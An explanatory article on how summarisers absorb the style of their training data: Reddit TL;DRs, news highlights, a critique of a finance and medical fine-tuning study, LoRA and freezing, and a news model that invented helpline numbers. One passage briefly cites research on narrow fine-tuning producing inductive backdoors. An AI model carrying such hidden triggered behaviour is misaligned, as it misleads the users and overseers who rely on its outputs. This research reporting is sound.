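# How community and specialised training data change the language of general summarisers

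## How a summariser picks up the language of its training data

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Current summarisers are language models, and most learn the task from texts paired with summaries that people wrote. Those people wrote in the style of a particular newspaper or forum, and the model can learn that style too. For example, a model trained on posts from an advice forum may end its summary of a company's annual report with a request for advice. This is a problem especially for a general summariser, which is meant to summarise any kind of text, not only the kind it trained on. Below, "platform language" means wording, forms of address and stock phrases that are particular to one website, forum or news outlet.

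Many summarisers have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the summary word by word, though most chat models have only a decoder. Training usually comes in stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of one task. In summarisation, each example includes a reference summary, the human-written text that the model learns to reproduce. Some developers add preference training, in which people or another model judge which of two outputs is better and the summariser learns to produce the preferred kind. OpenAI researchers did this with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

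The usual metric is ROUGE, which counts the words or word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE detects platform language poorly, because a model that writes "any advice?" scores higher whenever the reference contains the same words. It is also coarse. In the TL;DR Challenge, a 2019 competition to summarise Reddit posts, all five models scored between 18 and 20 on single-word ROUGE, but human raters saw larger differences. *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) reports that 137 of the raters' 300 written comments on the best-liked model were positive, compared with 56 of 300 for the least liked.

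### Why Reddit

Good summaries are expensive to commission, so researchers have collected them from Reddit, where people have written millions for free. Users of the site, which is divided into topic forums called subreddits, often add a short version to a long post and label it "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In 2017 Michael Völske and colleagues built the Webis-TLDR-17 dataset from these posts. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 3,848,330 pairs of post and summary. Later collections were smaller. For *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018), Kim, Kim and Kim collected 122,933 pairs from a subreddit for stories of personal blunders, which requires a TL;DR that describes the blunder and its consequences. *MentSum* (2022), a set of 24,119 mental health posts, uses Reddit because the posts are public and come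 with summaries.

The method for collecting this training data is fairly crude. Syed and colleagues describe searching for "TL;DR" in its many spellings, then removing posts by known bots, posts with more than one match and posts shorter than their own summaries. A search pattern that allows up to three characters between "tl" and "dr" will also match "abruptly dropped". *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022) reports having to fix this kind of error in the Reddit text used to train its finance and medical summarisers.

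TL;DRs tend to be more personal and informal than news summaries. Kim and colleagues print one whose writer left a chemistry textbook five hours away and is "now screwed for the rest of the semester". Syed and colleagues compare a Reddit example with one from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with highlights. The Reddit writer has been sick after an expensive anniversary dinner, and the TL;DR ends with "Feel horrible guilt and FOMO". The news highlights are about a space shuttle launch, and one of them reads "Shuttle will deliver final U.S. portion of the international space station". It contains no "I", no slang and no request to the reader. Forum writers often do want something from the reader, and those seeking advice may well put their question in the TL;DR. About two thirds of the 123,169 posts in OpenAI's filtered set concern relationships or relationship advice.

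TL;DRs also reuse much less of the original text than news summaries do. Gehrmann, Ziegler and Rush, in *Generating Abstractive Summaries with Finetuned Language Models*, found that 53.6% of the words in TL;DRs do not occur in the post, compared with 14.0% for CNN/Daily Mail. Researchers liked this because they wanted models that paraphrase instead of copying sentences. But a model that imitates TL;DRs has to get more than half its words from outside the post, and the source available to it is the vocabulary of other people's TL;DRs.

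### Phrases, voice and judgement

Stock phrases are the simplest thing for a model to pick up. The first models that Gehrmann and colleagues trained for the challenge tended to produce "This is not a problem", "edit: thank you for the gold" (gold was an award that Reddit users gave to posts they liked) and insults. The team then removed 516,000 training examples whose summaries were very short or contained "upvote", "downvote", "you'll be fine" or one of several other phrases and profanities. They reported no count of the phrases before or after the filtering, so the evidence is what they observed in their own models.

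A model can also pick up a voice from its training data, including who is speaking, to whom, how formally, and in what sentence structure. A list of forbidden strings won't catch this. In *A Pilot Study of Domain Adaptation Effect for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Hua and Wang (2017) trained a summariser on news stories from The New York Times and tested it on the newspaper's opinion pieces and reviews. Human summaries of those pieces usually name the writer and what the writer does, as in "janet maslin reviews john grisham book the king of torts", while news summaries start with the event. The news-trained model produced a garbled line beginning "interview with john grisham of legal thriller", which didn't mention the reviewer. A version trained first on news and then on opinion pieces produced "janet maslin reviews book the king of torts by john grisham".

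Training data also shapes a summariser's judgement about what matters, which is harder to see in a single output because a summary gives no sign of what it left out. News writers put the important facts first. Kim and colleagues measured this by using the opening of each text as its summary. On a version of ROUGE that rewards long matching sequences, these openings scored 36.2 for CNN/Daily Mail and 2.7 for the blunder stories. So a model can do well on news by learning to favour the first paragraph, but it will then miss the point of a forum post where the disaster comes near the end. Conversely, training on thousands of posts about relationships could teach a model to focus on the writer's feelings, which an annual report mostly lacks.

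Hua and Wang concluded that a summariser's ability to choose content carries over from one kind of text to another, but its style does not. Their own figures suggest that choosing content also depends partly on the training data, though less visibly than style does. They measured how often the input word that most influenced the model's choice of an output word also appeared in the human summary. For the model trained only on news, the figure was 29.6% on news and 15.9% on opinion pieces. Human summaries of opinion pieces reuse fewer words from the text, which might explain some of the fall, but the model trained on both kinds of text reached 26.1% on the same opinion pieces.

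### Copied and supplied

Forum language in a summary shows an effect of training only when the model has added it to what was in the input. If a forum thread is full of people begging for upvotes, its summary can correctly mention upvotes. But if upvotes appear in the summary of a hospital's annual report, the model has supplied the word itself. A count of forum words in a model's output mixes these two cases, so it will make any summariser look contaminated if the test texts come from the forum.

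The distinction matters because summarisers copy a great deal. The challenge models used far fewer new words than the human TL;DRs did, so much of the slang in their output probably came straight from the posts. The first person can be copied too, so a summary that uses "I" may simply be faithful to a first-person post. But if the source is a report with no narrator, the "I" has no source in the text.

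When a summariser adds a forum phrase that is not in its input, the phrase could come from either pre-training or fine-tuning, since pre-training text commonly includes Reddit as well. To separate the two, researchers can run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning, or through two models that differ only in their fine-tuning data, and count the phrases in the summaries that are absent from the input. They can also use this comparison to check whether a forum-trained model keeps forum asides that another model would drop.

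### The arithmetic of a mixed training set

Developers of general summarisers normally train on several sources at once. Write s for a source, such as a forum or a collection of reports. A model that has learned its training data well will then approximate

p(summary | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) × p(summary | text, s)

In words: take each source in turn, ask how probable it is that this text came from there, ask how probable the summary would be if it had, multiply, and add up the results. The first factor follows from Bayes' rule:

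p(s | text) = p(s) × p(text | s) / Σₛ′ p(s′) × p(text | s′)

Here p(s) is the source's share of the training mixture and p(text | s) is how likely that source is to produce such a text. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built a language model that does this calculation explicitly. It has a separate component for each of eight sources and uses Bayes' rule to weight them. They used it to predict the next word of a text, not to summarise. An ordinary summariser has no separate components, but the formula describes how it would behave if it fitted its data well.

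To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose forum posts make up 90% of the training mixture and reports 10%, and that 30% of forum summaries but no report summaries end with "any advice?". The model then receives a text that is four times as likely under the report source as under the forum. The forum's weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the reports' weight is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the forum's share of the total weight is 0.9 / 1.3, or 69%. The chance of "any advice?" is 30% of that, about 21%, even though the text looks like a report, because forum posts make up so much more of the mixture. If the mixture were split equally, the forum's share of the total weight would fall to 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%, and the chance of the phrase to 6%.

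The table gives the chance of the phrase for other texts, from one that fits both sources equally well to one that is plainly a report.

| How much likelier the text is under the report source | Forum 90% of mixture | Forum 50% of mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 27% | 15% |
| 4 times | 21% | 6% |
| 40 times | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 400 times | 0.7% | 0.07% |

A developer can therefore reduce leakage by changing the shares or by making the sources easier to tell apart. Changing the shares can make some predictions worse, however. When Gururangan and colleagues gave an ordinary model equal amounts of text from all eight sources, its predictions improved on average but got worse on Reddit, which had supplied far more text than any other source. If a summariser is fine-tuned on a forum alone, the sum has only one term, so the forum's weight is 100% whatever the input looks like. Only what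 the model retains from pre-training then keeps the phrase below its full 30%.

### From probabilities to words

How often a phrase with a 21% chance appears in summaries depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words. Sampling draws words at random in proportion to their probability, and would put "any advice?" on about one report summary in five. Many systems instead look for the most likely wording. At the end of the summary, such a system compares stopping, at 79%, with adding the phrase, at 21%, and always stops. The model has still learned the habit from forum summaries, but its output doesn't show it. If 80% of forum summaries ended with the phrase instead of 30%, its chance on the same report would rise to 55%, and the system would add it to every such summary.

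Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, observed this distortion in translation models. They picked ten words in the training data and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes, in proportions they controlled. Sampling from the trained model reproduced these proportions closely. Beam search, which approximates the most likely output by keeping a few of the most promising partial outputs at each step, used the more common substitute too often.

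A summariser that looks for the likeliest wording can still produce a rare phrase if that phrase is a complete output that never varies. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) explains why with a short calculation. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction of the training examples has one of 10 bad outputs instead. The likeliest single output is a good one as long as that fraction is below one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts. Probability is then spread so thinly across them that each bad output is likelier than any individual good one unless the bad fraction is below about 8 in 10³⁰. Above that fraction, even a perfect model of the data would rank a bad output first.

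Real models show the pattern in milder form. Ott and colleagues found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard translation datasets were copies, with the source sentence in place of its translation. On one of the two, beam search produced copies 2.6% of the time when it tracked a single candidate and 3.5% when it tracked twenty. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that when copies made up around 10% of the training data, around 50% of beam search's outputs were copies. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most likely reply of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and for 46 of 1,000 prompts it was a fixed placeholder for "no output". Gehrmann's first models may have settled on "edit: thank you for the gold" because that phrase has only one wording, while a good TL;DR can be worded in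 many ways, though the team did not test this explanation.

Later training can also narrow the style of a model's output, independently of the decoding method. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared models' continuations of stories from three sources, including The New Yorker, with the human originals. After post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, the models' continuations differed much less from source to source than the human ones did. The study used stories rather than summaries, but the result is what one would expect if one style were displacing the others.

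### Why anything leaks at all

On the formula alone, a good learner with long inputs should leak very little, because each word adds evidence about the source. If each word of a 300-word report is on average 2% more likely under the report source, and the words count as independent (real ones are not), the whole text is about 380 times as likely under that source. Even if forum posts make up 90% of the mixture, the chance of "any advice?" is about 0.7%. An annual report does not look much like a post about a ruined anniversary, so a model that used all this evidence would hardly ever confuse them.

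Some inputs, though, resemble nothing in the training set, so no source is a good match for them. Gururangan and colleagues could read the weights for each source directly from their model. For Reddit text, it gave about 80% of the weight to Reddit, 11% to general web pages and 8% to news. For Yelp restaurant reviews, which it had never trained on, it divided the weight among Amazon reviews, web pages and Reddit. For research papers on Covid-19, it divided the weight among medical papers and two kinds of news. A general summariser constantly receives unfamiliar text. Source labels, which state where the text in each training example came from, are meant to make the sources easier to separate.

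The larger difficulty is that an ordinary model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for every source, so an adjustment that makes forum summaries likelier can also slightly change the rest of its output. DEMix separates only part of the network by source and shares the rest. Switching off the Reddit component in a small version raised the model's error on Reddit text (measured as perplexity, where lower is better) from 34.4 to 47.8. A model that had never trained on that Reddit text scored 51.3, so some of what the first model had learned from Reddit apparently remained elsewhere in the network. The evidence is mixed, since on web pages and one of the news collections, the model with that source's component switched off did worse than the one that had never trained on the source.

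More direct evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compares 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material with the models they started from. The researchers gave both versions ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and subtracted one version's internal activity from the other's. Within the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), the difference already indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. They then amplified this difference while a model answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began explaining how to bake cakes. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which is roughly what one would expect if they had been applying habits from fine-tuning to text where those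 habits didn't fit.

None of those models was a summariser, and the cake recipe appeared only because the researchers had amplified the bias. They also suspect that the models showed a form of overfitting, because every example in their training sets shared one idea. TL;DRs vary far more in subject than those examples, though much less in form.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can noticeably change how it writes about others. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model that was fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds and began to answer as if in the 19th century on other subjects, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Researchers still disagree about why such side effects occur, and they are hard to predict from reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning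 researchers who tried to predict them from the training examples were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

Preference training may not catch the problem either, because a judge can't penalise a fault it doesn't detect. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers models that move from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks. A judge with no instructions about the subject area may rate an answer as helpful even if it answers a cooking question in the style of an engineer. The researchers had to build a second judge that marks such mismatches down.

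## Reddit summaries used to train finance and medical summarisers

Investment analysts and doctors have more to read than they have time for. To train summarisers for them, Brydon Parker and colleagues used Reddit posts by investors and patients. Their paper, *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022), recommends the resulting data for both specialised and general summarisers. For general ones, it advises freezing part of the model, which means leaving that part's parameters unchanged during fine-tuning, because the model may otherwise pick up "unwanted language and patterns from general Reddit data".

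### Collecting and cleaning the posts

Parker and colleagues used only the posts that open threads, not the comments, because opening posts tend to be longer and have better TL;DRs. A post had to contain both "TL" and "DR" and have a score (upvotes minus downvotes) above 1. To find the summary in each post, they adapted the code behind Webis-TLDR-17. The original code treated any TL;DR that wasn't at the start of a post as if it were at the end, so a label near the top could turn almost the whole post into a "summary". The new version also handles labels in the middle, and allows at most one character between "tl" and "dr".

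They then removed duplicates, pairs not in English, pairs with a summary of fewer than six words, and posts by bots or unidentified authors. Another rule, as printed, removes any summary with "equal to or fewer words than the content". This would delete nearly every real summary, so they presumably meant the reverse. The cleaning reduced 4.1 million pairs to 1,687,257, and they also drew two specialised sets from these.

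| Training set | Pairs | Main subreddits | Average words in post | Average words in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,687,257 | r/relationships (26%), r/tifu (3%) | 407 | 36 |
| Finance | 3,295 | r/wallstreetbets (33%), r/investing (19%) | 366 | 34 |
| Medical | 3,886 | r/AskDocs (100%) | 411 | 40 |

None of these rules concerns style. Gehrmann's team had deleted summaries containing phrases such as "upvote", but Parker and colleagues did not filter by phrase. Their score threshold keeps posts that other Reddit users liked, so it does not screen out Reddit's writing habits and might even favour them.

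The full set is mostly about everyday life. Its r/relationships posts alone come to about 440,000 pairs, more than 130 times the whole finance set. The specialised sets match their subjects better, but their writers are not professionals. On r/wallstreetbets, people swap stories about risky trades in their own slang, and on r/AskDocs, patients ask physicians questions. The paper's motivating examples, by contrast, are financial statements, investor calls and the many research articles on Covid-19. A patient's question about chest pain shares some vocabulary with a medical article but has a different purpose, so domain alignment (how closely the training texts match the texts the model will be used on) is weaker than one might expect from the label "medical". Parker and colleagues advise users to check that the language of the subreddits suits the business problem.

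### Four experiments on one model

Parker and colleagues started with BART, a summariser with twelve encoder and twelve decoder layers, pre-trained by restoring damaged text. They used a version already fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail news articles. In the first experiment, they tested this model unchanged. In the second, they froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder on the full Reddit set. In the third, they trained both the encoder and decoder on the same data. In the fourth, they started again from the news model and trained both on a specialised set alone. They split each set at random, using 60% for training, 20% for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 20% for testing.

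The published results use ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. Recall is the share of the reference summary's words or pairs that also appear in the model's summary, and precision is the share of the model's words or pairs that appear in the reference. The results below appear to be for the finance test set.

| Training after the news data | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-2 precision |
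|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.37 | 3.62 | 11.18 | 1.19 |
| All of Reddit, encoder frozen | 35.70 | 4.79 | 12.39 | 1.57 |
| All of Reddit, nothing frozen | 31.69 | 3.76 | 11.93 | 1.34 |
| Finance subreddits, nothing frozen | 36.94 | 4.54 | 12.18 | 1.42 |

The paper concludes that specialised training works best. Its main reported gain, 5 to 6 points, is the finance model's lead over the news model in ROUGE-1 recall. But the finance model leads only on that measure and trails the general Reddit model with the frozen encoder on the other three. The two models are practically tied on the usual combined score, the harmonic mean of average ROUGE-1 recall and precision, with about 18.3 for the finance model and 18.4 for the frozen-encoder model.

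Recall is also a lenient measure here, because a longer summary has more chances to include a given reference word and isn't penalised for the extra words. The researchers set a minimum length of 56 tokens, and the models' summaries averaged about 80 words, while half of the finance references had 24 words or fewer. All the models' summaries were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the gaps between the models, but it does help explain why precision is so low. The minimum may also have encouraged stock phrases, because the models had to reach it even when there was nothing left to add.

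The test set was small, at about 659 posts, and the table gives one score per model with no margin of error. Some of the test posts may also have been in the general models' training data. The finance posts are a subset of the full set, so if the researchers split the two sets independently, the general models trained on many of the finance test posts. The paper does not mention removing them. Any overlap would inflate the two general models' scores and make the finance model's result more impressive, since it matched the better of them after training on about 2,000 examples instead of a million.

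### How slang raises the score

Parker and colleagues attribute part of the finance model's score to the makeup of the test set. Posts from r/wallstreetbets were common in it, and the model scored higher by leaning more towards that forum's colloquial language and less towards financial text. The split was random, so the test set had roughly the same mix of forums as the training set, including about 217 posts from r/wallstreetbets.

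Suppose a post on r/wallstreetbets, whose members call each other "apes", has this TL;DR: "Put my savings into chip stocks, now down bad. Hold or fold, apes?" A plain summary might read: "The writer invested his savings in chip stocks, lost money and asks whether to sell." This is accurate, but it shares only "savings", "chip" and "stocks" with the reference, so its recall is 3 out of 13 words, or 23%. Adding "Hold or fold, apes?" to the end would match four more words and raise recall to 54%, but tell the reader nothing new about the post.

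Now suppose an editor writes the reference instead: "The writer lost his savings on chip stocks and wonders whether to sell."

| Summary | Forum reference: recall | Forum reference: precision | Editor's reference: recall | Editor's reference: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 20% | 85% | 73% |
| Plain, plus "Hold or fold, apes?" | 54% | 37% | 85% | 58% |

When the summary is scored against the editor's reference, the slang lowers precision but leaves recall at 85%. Platform language can therefore raise recall but never lower it, and single-word recall is the only measure on which the finance model came first.

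The explanation is still an interpretation. Parker and colleagues don't report scores for the r/wallstreetbets posts separately from the other 440 or so. If the finance model's advantage had shrunk or vanished on the others, that would have supported their account. The model would also have learned the slang they describe quickly. If the batch size of 1,024 in their list of settings applied to the finance run, each pass through the training data updated the model only about twice, and in most of their experiments the model stopped improving after a few passes.

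Any summariser tested on text from the platform it was trained on has this problem, and one solution is to test it on text from another source. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) includes models fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail and tested on medical papers from PubMed, and others trained on one news collection and tested on another with a different summary style. The paper examines how well models withstand small changes to a prompt, but the same design would suit a study of platform language.

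Changing the test text is not enough if the metric can't detect differences between the summaries. *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (2025) compares summarisers trained in the same field as the test text with summarisers trained in other fields. Automatic scores for the two groups were often close, but human annotators saw more of a difference. They rated the cross-field summaries as equal or better in only 10% of cases for news and 12% for science, but in 64% for law.

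### What the sample summaries contain

Parker and colleagues print summaries that the news model, a general Reddit model and a specialised model wrote for two medical posts and one finance post. They leave out the posts, partly to protect the posters' privacy, so readers can't check directly which phrases a model copied and which it added.

The news model, which had never trained on a TL;DR, produced a medical summary containing the greeting "Hello docs of reddit!" It almost certainly copied this platform language from the post. The model also had its own habits, such as inviting readers to share their experiences on a Facebook page.

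The finance samples are about exchange-traded funds. The general Reddit model's summary ends with a question about what readers think of the opportunities. The finance model's summary is chattier and harder to follow. In it, buying in now "would be great for me but not you or your investor", and short-term returns "will go both ways!" Addressing "you" is odd in a summary, although the post may have contained something similar. None of r/wallstreetbets's best-known slang appears, so the sample is a better example of casual tone than of vocabulary picked up from the subreddit.

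The researchers preferred the content of the Reddit-trained models' summaries. In the first medical sample, the general model's summary mentions "my heart attack last night", while the medical model's summary correctly notes that the patient was sure it wasn't one. Parker and colleagues suggest that training on TL;DRs teaches a model to keep such facts because TL;DRs are intended to replace the post, whereas news highlights encourage people to read on. This is a good reason to use Reddit, but the medical model's summary also includes the question "What do you think is going on", which would be out of place in a summary of a clinical trial.

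All of these samples summarise Reddit posts, so the experiments include no case of forum language appearing in summaries of other kinds of text, which is the danger for a general summariser.

### Freezing the encoder

The advice to freeze layers is based on a four-point difference in ROUGE-1 recall on the full Reddit set, which was 35.70 with the encoder frozen and 31.69 with nothing frozen. Parker and colleagues suggest that training the encoder on the full set may have been counterproductive because most of it comes from forums whose language is very different from that of finance. This is plausible, since an encoder that adjusts to a million posts, a quarter of them about relationships, could get worse at processing posts about arbitrage. For the specialised sets, where the forums match the test data, they found that freezing nothing worked best.

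However, this is a reason to expect the model to understand its input better, and the warning is about the summaries it writes. The decoder generates every word of the summary, and in the frozen-encoder experiment it was still trained on a million TL;DRs. If that training makes it end summaries with a request for advice, freezing the encoder won't remove the habit. Freezing might help indirectly by keeping the encoder's representations of company reports very different from those of forum posts, so that the decoder is less likely to apply forum habits to the reports. Nobody has tested this on these models.

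The reference summaries are also TL;DRs, so the ROUGE scores can't show whether the frozen model scored higher because it chose better content or because it imitated Reddit more closely. Parker and colleagues did not count platform language in either model's output. It is also unclear which model wrote the general Reddit samples. The researchers say they omit the samples from experiment 2, which they describe as the one that trained both halves of the model, but their list of experiments gives experiment 2 as the one with the frozen encoder. A direct test would be to count the forum phrases each model adds when it summarises text from outside Reddit.

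Evidence from other models suggests that style depends heavily on the parts of a model that encoder freezing leaves trainable. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) looks for individual units in a language model whose activity distinguishes one prose style from another, and finds them mainly in the late layers, with few in layers 0 to 15. This evidence is correlational and comes from a different kind of model, but it does not support the idea that protecting the early stages of processing keeps a style out. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) does almost the opposite of freezing the encoder and training the decoder. It trains a model on toxic Reddit text so that the model learns to understand such text without learning to write it.

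Also freezing most of the decoder restricts the writing more, but has a drawback. Zhao and Chen (2022), in *To Adapt or to Fine-tune*, used a set-up close to Parker's. They took a smaller BART trained on CNN/Daily Mail and trained it further on BBC summaries, which differ greatly in style. They compared training all the parameters, training only the last decoder layer, and training adapters, which are small modules (here about 10% of the model's size) added to a mostly frozen network. The scores below combine ROUGE-1 recall and precision.

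| BBC training examples | All parameters | Adapters | Last decoder layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306,500 | 34.48 | 32.94 | 30.20 |
| 3,065 | 27.27 | 27.32 | 23.06 |
| 31 | 19.69 | 20.74 | 16.30 |

Training only the last layer gave the worst match to BBC summaries at every training-set size, but ROUGE doesn't show whether the model had learned less of the BBC's style or chosen worse content. Adapters did as well as full training with 3,065 examples, about the size of Parker's finance set. They clearly learned the style. One BBC summary begins "Saudi Arabia is to allow its women athletes", and the adapter model's version uses the same headline construction, "Saudi Arabia is to allow women", but wrongly names the Games as the "2012 Winter Olympics".

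### Low-rank adapters

The most widely used adapter today is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original model and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform the signal at each layer. For an original matrix W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B, so the number of trainable values falls from m × n to r × (m + n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it falls from about 16.8 million to 65,536.

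Most of the evidence suggests that such a small correction can pick up the training platform's mannerisms along with the task, because mannerisms are easy to learn. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) includes the kind of count that Parker's study lacks. Every answer in its training data follows a fixed format with parts called Solution, Method and Teaching Points. Before fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters used the "Solution" marker in 9% of its answers and "Method" in 17%. Afterwards it used both in 100%, at all three LoRA settings. Its answers also moved closer to the reference answers, so a similarity score alone would have shown only an improvement. The developers wanted this format, but training an adapter does not separate the wanted regularities in its data from the unwanted ones.

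Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined which words fine-tuning changes. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly the original model ranked each token when given the same preceding text. A token outside the original model's top three counted as shifted. LoRA shifted far fewer tokens than full fine-tuning, and the ones it shifted were mainly stylistic words, such as "typically", and words that open a response, such as "However". Full fine-tuning shifted words of every kind.

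In the same study, human experts judged whether false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers came from related training examples. They traced 87% of these phrases to the training set for full fine-tuning and 13.9% for LoRA. A summariser trained with LoRA might therefore reproduce fewer specific claims from other people's posts while still sounding like them. However, these were older models answering instructions, and the study did not separate the language of one website from style in general.

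Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can learn quite fine differences in style. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports that LoRA improved a model's fit to the style of a news corpus by 93.3%. Prompting alone achieved 76.7%, but on a different text, *Don Quixote*, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Measuring style separately from subject is harder. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, had a model write abstracts of scientific papers in the style of particular authors, and trained a classifier to guess the author. The classifier was right for 53.2% of the real abstracts, 49.8% of those written with a rank-8 adapter, and 31.0% of those written with no information about the author, because the topic helped identify the author. The adapter therefore closed about 85% of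 the gap between the abstracts written without author information and the real ones, but made the writing somewhat less fluent.

Popp and colleagues also applied one author's style to another author's paper, which is closer to the situation of a general summariser. The classifier recognised the intended author in only 0.3% of cases, no better than chance. The researchers could not tell whether the style did not carry over to the new topic or the classifier could not recognise it there.

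### Forgetting less

Freezing weights and using adapters have been better at limiting forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. A model that still writes ordinary prose well can use it instead of the forum's style. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on general tests with LoRA, an adapter method, and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 0.567 and 0.559.

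The advantage also depends on how developers train the model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates and when they trained a model on six tasks in turn. The second result is a concern for a summariser that learns from news, then Reddit, then finance forums. They traced much of the forgetting to a few strong new directions in the weight matrices. In one model, shrinking the strongest of these in each matrix removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%.

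Freezing part of a model may work mainly by limiting what the model learns. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that, whichever part the researchers froze, forgetting fell along with the number of new facts the model learned. If the same is true of style, freezing enough of a summariser to keep out Reddit's language will also reduce what it learns about summarising from the Reddit data.

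Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found an exception for words that never occur in the new training data. When a model trains on a word, the output parameters for that word move towards the current context, and those for every other word move slightly away. If a word never occurs in the new data, its parameters only move away. Each movement is tiny, but the usual training algorithm rescales consistent movements into full-sized steps. When the researchers trained English-centred models on Korean, freezing the affected output parameters prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, without reducing what the models learned.

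The benefit depended on unfamiliar vocabulary. With ordinary English instructions, freezing all the output parameters removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models that keep input and output parameters separate. Reddit posts are probably closer to that case, although a model could still get worse at predicting financial terms that rarely occur in relationship posts. Han and colleagues measured prediction error on the kinds of text the models had learned earlier, so their results don't show whether freezing would make a model use fewer forum phrases.

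Adapters may be more useful for removing a habit that a developer has already identified. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) concerns chatbots' overuse of a figure of speech in which a writer rejects one description and substitutes another. In a pilot, preference training failed to correct the overuse, but a LoRA adapter trained on 797 plainly worded responses succeeded. Developers can vary the adapter's strength when they run the model. The same approach could target the phrase "any advice?", but the adapter might also remove legitimate uses or change a text's meaning, a risk the essay acknowledges.

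## A news summariser that added helpline numbers to unrelated text

Training on news also affects a summariser's language. Parker and colleagues started from Facebook's *bart-large-cnn*, a version of BART fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail articles and their highlights. People use the model to summarise all sorts of text, and its Hugging Face entry showed about 1.3 million downloads in September 2026. In about 2023, a user reported that it was adding suicide-prevention helplines to summaries of texts that had nothing to do with suicide.

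### Chess tips and the Samaritans

The user was summarising about 12,000 texts written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model. In a thread titled *Hallucinations about "Suicide Prevention Line"??*, the user wrote that almost all the summaries gave contact details for the Samaritans, a British charity that people in distress can call, and for a US suicide helpline. One of the texts was a list of ten tips for winning at chess. Its summary starts with five accurate sentences, mostly copied from the tips. The rest is not in the original text. It recommends a chess website and a £16.99 "Chess Handbook" with a print run of 1,000 copies, gives both helplines, and ends with contact details for chess organisations.

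The post's other summary is of advice on managing elderly patients' medicines. It gives the helpline notice, then repeats it in several variations, with a second US phone number and some garbled web addresses. These additions are irrelevant and could also do harm, because a reader who needed help might try one of them.

Other users in the thread had seen the same notice. One tested the model on a single line in which a robot says hello and offers to help. The summary repeated the greeting in different arrangements, then gave a Daily Mail email address and promised to feature the best responses in a weekly "Newsquiz". Parker and colleagues also noticed that the model often ended summaries by recommending a web address, an email or a post on social media. In one of their finance samples, the model attributed the argument to a columnist with a series "on Sunday nights at 10pm ET/PT".

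These are user reports and informal observations, not a controlled study. The first user posted only two of the 12,000 summaries and gave no exact count. Still, the thread contains clues about the cause.

### The forced minimum length

The likely trigger is a line in the user's code that set the minimum summary length to 250 tokens. Facebook's defaults are a minimum of 56 and a maximum of 142. Another user in the thread reported that the model started inventing contact details when the minimum was much higher. The chess text is about 300 words long, or roughly 400 tokens at a typical three quarters of a word per token, so its summary had to be at least about 60% as long as the original.

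The accurate part of the chess summary is 66 words long, and that of the medicines summary is 53. Human summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail test set average 52 words (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*). The model therefore seems to have written a summary of about the length it had learned, and then had to keep writing.

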